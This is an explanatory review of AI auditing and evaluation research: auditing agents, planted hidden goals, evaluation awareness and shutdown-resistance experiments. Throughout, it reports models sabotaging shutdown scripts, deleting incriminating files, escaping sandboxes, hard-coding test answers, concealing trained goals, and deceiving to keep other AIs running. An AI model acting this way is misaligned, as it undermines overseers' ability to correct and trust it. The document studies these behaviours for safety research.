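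The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random sample from the archive and writes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It adjusts the difficulty if the tasks are too easy for the subject. It compares the proposal with the most similar ones in the archive and discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. The archive records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

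With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers could not find online. But when told to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it left "Dog" in place. It also failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence.

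Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their scores agreed with the automatic ones at an F1 of 0.86. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of answers marked correct that really were correct, and *R* is the share of correct answers that the scorer marked correct. The scorer was slightly lenient and agreed less with people on very difficult tasks, so the "capabilities" discovered through those tasks need the most checking.

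The list depends heavily on which model writes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new ones in 46 groups, compared with 25 groups when GPT-4o wrote its own. Many of the additional tasks were stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. Even after 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new, so the search was still incomplete. Each task was a single written question and answer, so the search could not find behaviours that develop over a long conversation or when a model can use tools.

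### Staged conversations

Automated auditing agents can look for some of these behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) takes "seed instructions", which are short plain-English descriptions of scenarios to try. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tools and documents that the scenario needs, and talks to the target model over many turns. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation, and researchers read the highest-scoring transcripts.

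The first release came with 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. Several models, acting as agents inside fictional organisations, tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. The researchers read transcripts from one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and varied four factors that might matter, one at a time. Models reported wrongdoing less often when the organisation's leaders were not involved. But some still tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents described the water as safe. So the behaviour to explain was odder than models simply reporting wrongdoing, because it depended partly on how a scenario resembled a story.

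Petri's main limitation is that people have to think of the scenarios. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions to increase the chance of unexpected finds. The conversations can also look artificial, which makes evaluation awareness more likely. For audits of reward hacking, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised the transcripts' score for passing as real use from 4.6% to 32.8%.

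Petri can show that a behaviour exists, but not how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures this for a behaviour the researcher has already named. One model interprets the description of the behaviour, others write scenarios and act them out, and a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. On 40 transcripts that people also scored, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

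Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten pairs of models. In each pair, one model had instructions to show a quirk and the other did not. Bloom distinguished the two models in nine of the pairs, all except the one for self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts for that pair, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one, so the test had revealed a natural behaviour that could go on the list of behaviours to explain.

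### The auditing game

Researchers can tell what a search misses only if someone already knows what there is to find. In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a reward-hacking goal and then trained it further to conceal that goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The 2025 study also introduced one of the techniques that later auditors used. Chat models normally write only the assistant's side of a conversation, but an investigator can have one write the user's side, where it may reveal things it was trained to hide as the assistant.

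Three successes in four attempts show that people can find a concealed goal, but the sample is too small to give a detection rate. People can't play again once they know the answer, and there are few qualified replacements. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning.

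These figures may overstate how well the agents perform, because Anthropic used the same game to develop them. The figures also depend on how much access the agents have to the model they are testing. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which prompting models and reading their replies was not enough to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

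Anthropic tested a second agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but this required people to review many suspicious transcripts. It also found a behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, in which some conversations drift towards a spiritual theme. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

### How often auditors are right

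*AuditBench* provides the broadest set of detection rates. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to teach the model not to disclose it, for a total of 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

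| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes varied text fragments for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that sets up varied conversations in which the target writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A steering vector meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

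The three best tools required no access to the model's internals. Without the second model to supply variety, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because agents rarely used them well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation. With those models, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs after it saw features related to AI governance, up from 1 in 16. In another case, features about competitive programming were a clue that the model hard-coded the answers to software tests, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed it.

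The success rates measure detection and do not account for false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so an auditor that suspected every model would always have been right. A successful run could also include nine false guesses. Some tools produced false leads. Models with the honesty vector often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agents wasted effort on these confessions.

To measure false alarms, researchers have to include benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor while claiming to fix it, and the other two were benign. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. One researcher, who did not know which versions were saboteurs, had two hours to classify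 the models and got all five right.

Neither benign model was falsely accused, but two models are too few to estimate the true rate of false accusations well. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The benign models also looked suspicious in places. For example, one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

The automated part of the audit did much worse on its own, flagging only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but its summaries omitted them, and their scores had little effect on averages taken over thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. The researcher found these transcripts by reading the highest-scoring ones himself. An average score is therefore a poor way to decide which rare behaviours go on the list.

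### Finding only what the prompt describes

One objection is that these graders and auditors recognise only what they have been told to look for, which would make "discovery" a slower way of testing for known problems. The AuditBench results partly support this. Petri's default scenarios focus on high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read its transcripts questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the transcripts found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without them, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60.

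Researchers can prompt a model to look for anything strange without specifying what. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor sorted transcripts by a score for "unprompted bizarre behavior" and found many of the incriminating ones this way. Google DeepMind also gave its graders broad instructions. Petri's judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even when their instructions ruled this out, so Anthropic added categories to catch such cases.

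The objection is therefore too strong, but a narrower version of it is right. A broad prompt catches behaviour that a language model can flag as odd from a single transcript. The Gemma model's assumption that its users were women might not look odd in any one conversation, and even the methods designed to compare models missed it.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

The detection rates come from behaviours that researchers planted, which may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives one reason. Training a model on one narrow behaviour alters a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out.

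AuditBench shows that agents' success depends heavily on how a behaviour was planted and how the model was trained to conceal it. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour with documents describing it and used the weaker of their two kinds of concealment training, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged across tools. When they used example conversations and the stronger concealment training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The text-continuation tool did best on the document-trained models, probably because it prompts a model to produce the kind of text used in its training. Both the success rates and the ranking of the tools may therefore be different for behaviours that nobody planted.

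Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. These models were specially trained not to disclose their behaviour, whereas a model that merely flatters its users normally would not be. Some natural behaviours are also common enough to notice in ordinary use, as Bloom's result on self-promotion suggests.

Researchers have found behaviours that nobody planted, including Gemini's displays of emotion and the attempts to report harmless companies, which shows that these searches work outside laboratory exercises. But they don't know how many such behaviours the searches missed, whereas they can count the misses when an agent is looking for ten planted ones.

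## Checking what a result shows before explaining it

Researchers can set out to explain a behaviour they have described wrongly, as could easily have happened with the attempts to report harmless companies. Three better-known results carry the same risk. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on a set of misalignment tests, which check whether a model acts against the wishes of its developers or users. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown. In each case, researchers changed how they scored or set up the test and found that the first description was wrong or incomplete.

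### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these are capabilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly when a model's size or computing budget passes a threshold. On a test that gives the model a few worked examples, an ability counts as emergent if models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Examples include multi-step reasoning and translation. These abilities are an obvious target for interpretability researchers, because something presumably changes inside the network at the threshold.

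Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make improvement look sudden, while linear or continuous metrics show it as smooth and predictable. Exact match, a common metric of the first kind, gives credit only when the whole answer is right.

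If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten right is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If larger models raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.7, the exact-match score barely rises. If still larger models raise *p* from 0.8 to 0.99, the share of questions they get right jumps from about one in ten to nine in ten. Small tests make the jump look sharper. At *p* = 0.5, a model gets about one question in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to lack the ability completely.

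The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the sharp changes in OpenAI's GPT-3 family appeared on longer answers, as the formula predicts. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that most of the curves became smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues re-plotted published results with continuous metrics.

For these tasks, a jump in the whole-task score isn't evidence of a sudden change in mechanism, because multiplying the success rates of the individual steps is enough to produce it. There may be nothing special happening inside the network at the threshold, so researchers would do better to ask how the model performs a single step and why it improves. The jump still matters to anyone using the model, since a ten-step calculation with one mistake is usually useless. Forecasters who want to know when models will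 become useful or dangerous at long tasks should therefore watch the whole-task score.

The argument applies only when a score multiplies many steps together or imposes a cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be genuine. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* later listed several candidates, including modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and translation from French to English, where changing the metric does not remove the jump. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count emergent abilities. That score divides the total rise in performance by the median step between successive models, so four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10 = 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, even though most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

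*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests the objection on multiple-choice exams. The researchers scored partly trained models by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the correct option, and by the Brier score. To calculate the Brier score, they took the squared difference between the probability the model gave each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. They summed these over the options and averaged the totals over the questions. All three measures began to improve only when the models' pre-training loss, their average error in predicting text, fell below a certain value.

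The threshold therefore remains when the metric changes. But it only marks where improvement begins, and performance could climb slowly from there rather than leap. The researchers then redefined an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. This definition doesn't require the ability to appear suddenly, so it would cover almost anything a model learns.

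Chance in training may explain other jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many models to add and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set details such as a network's starting weights. Their results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. To check whether exact match had created the clusters, the researchers switched to a continuous score, the model's loss on the answer token it predicted worst, and found that the clusters remained.

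Someone who trains one model at each size could mistake this for an effect of size, because a jump may only reflect which cluster each run ended up in. It would then be better to explain why near-identical training runs end so differently. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. Like grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, these results come from small networks, and it is unclear how many of the jumps in large commercial models have the same cause.

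A test may also measure a different ability from the one it is named after. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a conclusion by Sheng Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt). If they are right, a researcher trying to explain how a large model came to do a dozen different tasks should first study how it uses examples.

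### A perfect score from a suspicious model

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports Anthropic's safety tests of the model, which the company released in September 2025. In one test, researchers gave the model 100 "honeypot" prompts, invented scenarios in which it works as an agent and has a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model took no misaligned actions, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The result may therefore not show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and a researcher would need to check that before asking what makes it so well behaved.

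Models rarely do anything harmful when they say they are in a test. Throwing out those responses and scoring the rest works only if a model always mentions its suspicions. To look for suspicions the model didn't mention, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model with an earlier snapshot from its training. The feature whose activity had grown most on the honeypot prompts was one for fake or suspicious content.

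The researchers then tried to remove the suspicion with 14 steering vectors. Ten were features for things such as fiction, fakery and living in a simulation. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the model's internal activity on the sentence "The following is a real scenario" from its activity on the same sentence with "fictional" in place of "real". The difference is a direction that roughly represents fictionality. They steered the model away from one direction at a time and reran the 100 prompts.

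Each of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests significantly less often. With most of them, the model took misaligned actions on five or fewer of the prompts, and the highest rate for any vector was 8–9%.

The experiment doesn't show that 8% is the model's true rate of misalignment once the test-taking behaviour is removed. The figure is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the strength of the steering to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. The sample is also small. Eight failures in 100 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%, and the original zero is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Finally, the scenarios closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training, which may partly explain why the model did well.

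Steering might also cause bad behaviour by itself. Strong enough steering can garble a model's reasoning, which might lead it to delete files without considering what they are. Anthropic checked this by steering along ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other features. The model took no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that steering in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause them. The comparison is less exact for the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because their strengths varied.

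The control also can't show exactly what subtracting the chosen vectors removed. A direction could combine "this is a test" with something like "behave ethically", and subtracting it would then weaken both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features are about good behaviour, but cannot rule it out. The feature for fake or suspicious content is somewhat concerning because it also promotes the word "fraud". Suppressing it might make a model worse at detecting wrongdoing, whether or not the model treats the situation as real.

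Two of the steered responses suggest different explanations. In one, the model finished its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without comment, which Anthropic says could mean the steering had damaged its reasoning. In the other, with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained a system on private user data after writing that this broke the company's policy, so it had clearly noticed the wrongdoing.

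Studying unsteered behaviour avoids the problem. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of the model, which sometimes misbehaved without steering. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features was slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were misaligned. So the features seem to play some part in the model's ordinary good behaviour, but they explain little of the variation.

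The effect of steering also varied with the scenario. Steering raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few on 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, but the number stayed at zero on a set of prompts about financial crime. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts, more than the new model did under any of the steering tested. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to account for part of the improvement on some tests, and the rest looks genuine.

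In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it was in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, the snapshot did no better than its predecessors. The ability to recognise tests had stayed about the same, while mentioning them had become far more common. A useful explanation would therefore cover why training made suspicion so prominent and how suspicion changes what the model does next. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to deceive anyone, and suggests that recognising a test may simply bring its ethical principles to mind.

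### Evaluation awareness in later models

Since then, Anthropic's models have become more likely to identify scenarios as tests. For Claude Haiku 4.5, released the month after Sonnet 4.5, the company declined to publish full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the model often recognised the scenarios as tests and that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies.

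Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the model became modestly more likely to go along with misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two interpretations from the system card. The tests may have understated how often the model would help with misuse in real conditions. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, which it would also do with real users. On the second interpretation, the steering removes a safeguard that the model would have in ordinary use, so the steered result overstates the danger. Researchers could distinguish the two by steering the model on recorded misuse attempts by real users and seeing whether it refuses less often.

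Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluations significantly more often than earlier models. By November, it was using a different measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript and a judge model scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

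These percentages measure how often awareness affected a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse. cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how much to discount the other safety results. A model could be highly aware of tests and still behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, which is what Anthropic says it wants.

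This gap makes an apparently dramatic improvement hard to interpret. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is both the most suspicious model and the best behaved, as Sonnet 4.5 was. But Opus 5.5 escaped in only 3.3% of scenarios, even though its awareness score was almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. This comparison is weak evidence, because awareness measured in one kind of test may not carry over to another, but it suggests that something besides suspicion contributed to the drop.

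### Gemini and the shutdown command

In 2025, Palisade Research gave several models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. A Live Science article about Palisade's follow-up work, *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, raised the possibility of a "survival drive". If models have such a drive, explaining it would be a high priority.

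Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request tasks one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third task came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down, so complying meant abandoning the work. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports the results of 1,000 episodes under each of five conditions.

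| What the model was up against | Share of episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An advance warning that it must comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus a threat to wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown after the task was finished | 100% |

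The 7% looks alarming partly because of the scoring. The team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next task as non-compliance, including attempts to save results or submit answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and by that standard Gemini had complied every time it received an instruction to allow shutdown. More worryingly, Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run, even after the advance warning.

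The team read the reasoning from the episodes with the advance warning. Whenever Gemini didn't comply, it wrote that it had to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. Written reasoning can misrepresent what a model is doing, so the team tested the explanation by changing the instructions. On their account, Gemini had two conflicting orders from the same user, and it was unclear which took priority. If so, the behaviour to explain is how a model ranks conflicting instructions. Google DeepMind calls the danger an accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intends, rather than a model pursuing its own agenda.

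The 100% figure under the priority instruction is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A model with no interest in its own survival would comply, but so would a model with some interest in it and a stronger tendency to follow explicit orders. The test that threatened to wipe the model has the same weakness, because the team added the threat only after making the priority clear. Adding the threat to the ambiguous version would reveal more, since compliance might fall below 84%. The last row of the table is better evidence, because the model had neither an instruction to put shutdown first nor an unfinished task, and it complied every time. A strong survival drive should have produced some resistance.

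The test leaves other possibilities open. A thousand episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The team accepts that resistance could return in a modified environment, and that Gemini could have a mild preference for self-preservation that this environment is too noisy to detect. Gemini also may not have believed the threat. In the original set-up, it wondered in 33% of non-compliant episodes whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With an advance warning, there were fewer non-compliant episodes, but it wondered this in 89% of them. If it took the shutdown for a puzzle, neither its resistance nor its compliance is good evidence of how it would respond to a real one.

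How well the priority instruction worked also depended on its wording. Google DeepMind's version eliminated resistance in both o3 and the smaller o4-mini, over 500 episodes each. Palisade told models that allowing shutdown should override "literally any other instruction". This generally reduced resistance, but o3 still sabotaged some shutdowns, and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 97% of the time, up from 93%. Palisade's prompts also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind ran them in its own environment. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It reports that models were, surprisingly, less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it came from the user.

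Ambiguity is therefore a good explanation of Gemini's behaviour in this environment, but it doesn't account for Grok 4's. Grok 4's behaviour also doesn't show that resistance is common. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review, notes that most of Palisade's results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the modest claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Evidence for the first claim is only a small part of an argument for the second.

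In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a commenter and one of the researchers disagreed about what would count as self-preservation. The commenter argued that a capable model will tend to resist shutdown for the sake of whatever task it has, because staying on helps with almost any goal. This was always the worry, the commenter said, rather than an innate drive. The commenter added that an explicit instruction can suppress the resistance in one case, but developers can't write an instruction for every case. The researcher replied that reasoning "shutdown would stop me finishing this task" is much narrower than a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that this narrower reasoning explains all the results. The commenter answered that the narrower reasoning would grow into the general tendency as models get better at planning.

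They mostly agree about what Gemini did and disagree about what it predicts. More runs of the maths problems won't settle that, but studies in which a model has no task at stake might help. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) summarises one example, research at two Californian universities in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception, without being told to, to prevent other AI systems from being shut down. The summary is machine-written and gives no rates, but a model protecting another system is not simply trying to finish its own maths problems.

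### What a score is supposed to measure

In all these cases, researchers made the mistake of treating a score as a direct measurement of something inside the model (a new ability, good values, a wish to survive) without saying how that thing would produce the score. Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson propose a remedy in their position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026, first posted in 2025). They argue that a score supports only an inference about capability, and that the inference depends on a theory of what it means to be capable.

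Most AI tests implicitly use the simplest such theory, which psychologists developed for human exams in the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with ability, so asking more questions brings the average closer to the truth. This is reasonable for a student who sometimes misreads a question. Jo and Wilson argue that it fails for language models, whose errors shift systematically with the wording, the settings and the context. They therefore add terms for these:

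φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Here x is the wording of the question, h is the settings, such as how randomly the model chooses words, and c is the surrounding context.

The formula was written for capabilities, but it also applies to a tendency such as complying with shutdown. Gemini's rates of 7%, 84% and 100% differ because of x, and their average, 64%, doesn't describe its behaviour at any of the three values of x. With Sonnet 4.5, the problem is in c, because every honeypot looks somewhat like a test. Running a thousand more would give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it is suspicious.

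Other theories break the score down further. Item response theory gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(*a*θ − *b*), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills and specify which skills each question requires. Calculating 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires both addition and subtraction. Cognitive diagnostic models also allow for slips, in which the model being tested has the skills but answers wrongly, and for guesses, in which it lacks them but answers correctly.

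"Guesses" include shortcuts, some of which take considerable ability of another kind. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answer key. A higher score could then reflect skill at identifying benchmarks, and someone trying to explain how the model searches the web would be studying the wrong runs.

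Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same answers from seven small open models on eight tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier. Two of the theories also produced different scores for social reasoning. In one, recommending films depends on social reasoning, so bad recommendations counted as evidence that a model lacked that skill. The other also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, and the models' social reasoning scores were markedly higher under it. A researcher who used only the first of these two theories might try to explain a deficit that doesn't exist.

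Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" that answers four questions. What should a higher score mean? Do the tasks have an underlying structure, such as a set of skills that different questions share? Which sources of variation does the test average over, and which does it hold fixed? Do the conclusions hold under other plausible theories? To answer the first question, researchers debating emergent abilities would have had to say whether they meant single steps or complete answers. To answer the third, researchers running the shutdown tests would have had to say which instructions they were holding fixed.

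Recording these choices on a card doesn't guarantee that they are right. The richer theories need someone to decide in advance which skills each question requires. Even the simple theory, once it allows for wording, assumes that the effects of wording cancel out over all the natural ways of asking a question. Nobody knows the full range of those ways, and it is especially hard to say what counts as a natural way to tell a model that it is about to be shut down.

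Jo and Wilson consider the objection that benchmarks should mainly predict what happens in real use, whatever they measure. They accept that real-world performance is the final test, but argue that an explicit theory helps people see what a benchmark predicts and why it might fail. Anthropic's pilot of Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the need for such a theory. Anthropic monitored about 10% of the model's actions in its coding tool, Claude Code, and found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models. But routine programming seldom gives a model the chance to destroy evidence of its own misconduct, so the pilot couldn't directly check the honeypot result.

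## Ranking by possible harm

Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would destroy evidence of its own misconduct matters more than how it adds two small numbers, because being wrong about the first question could do real damage. Many researchers and regulators rank targets this way, starting with whatever could cause the most harm or whatever someone has to know before making a decision, such as whether to release a model. These two criteria often lead to the same target, but not always, because people sometimes know enough to act on a grave danger without knowing what causes it.

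### When nobody needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that people use some systems without asking for explanations, such as software that places adverts, machines that sort mail by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance systems. They consider an explanation unnecessary if bad results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it despite its imperfections.

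The aircraft example shows that severity alone doesn't make an explanation necessary. A mid-air collision is a disaster, but the collision-avoidance system's job is easy to state, and engineers have long experience of how it performs.

People need an explanation when the problem is *incompletely specified*, meaning that they can't state everything they want from the system in a form they can test. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and allow for that, but they can't allow for a requirement they have left out. For example, a clinical system might aim to control patients' cholesterol without considering whether they will stick to the treatment. A lender might protect the groups it thought of and miss a bias it never considered. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail.

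By this standard, explaining how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is a low priority, even though it is one of the better understood things a language model does. Anyone can specify addition completely and check the answer with a calculator. Whether a model would sabotage its developer's work is a much higher priority, because the consequences could be serious and no set of tests covers every opportunity to do so.

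The criterion is more useful for ruling targets out than for ranking the rest. Most of what people ask of a general-purpose language model, from giving advice to writing software, is incompletely specified, so most of its behaviours remain on the list. The criterion also admits targets unrelated to harm, such as scientific understanding, which Doshi-Velez and Kim treat as an incomplete problem because nobody can fully state in advance what would count as knowledge.

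### How the use changes the ranking

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ranks explanations by their stakes for the people who receive them. The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* advises organisations that use AI in decisions about individuals to first prepare explanations of why the system reached a decision and who is responsible for it. They should then choose what else to explain based on the sector, the use and the possible effect on the person. Software that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer needs far less explanation than software that prioritises patients in a critical care unit.

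In one of the ICO's examples, a hiring tool's training data links all-male schools with success in executive jobs. The tool may discriminate against other applicants, so the employer should explain how it has dealt with fairness. In another, a system that helps radiologists find cancer in scans may fail unexpectedly on an unfamiliar image and cause catastrophic harm to a patient, so evidence of safety and performance comes first. The ICO admits that choosing is inexact, and that some people will want the explanations an organisation ranked lower.

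This guidance covers what organisations should tell people, not what researchers should investigate. A hospital could supply much of the safety explanation from test results without anyone looking inside the network. But the principle also applies to research, because a target's priority depends on where people use the system as well as on how the system works. This makes ranking difficult for general-purpose models, since the same model might sort both a retailer's complaints and a hospital's referrals.

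High stakes also affect what kind of explanation people need. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) give the example of a service robot that does something surprising. Its user may accept a plausible explanation of the behaviour, even if it isn't the true one. Someone investigating an accident needs the actual reason for the decision. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, investigators would also want to know how its training led to the mistake, because that may suggest where it will happen again.

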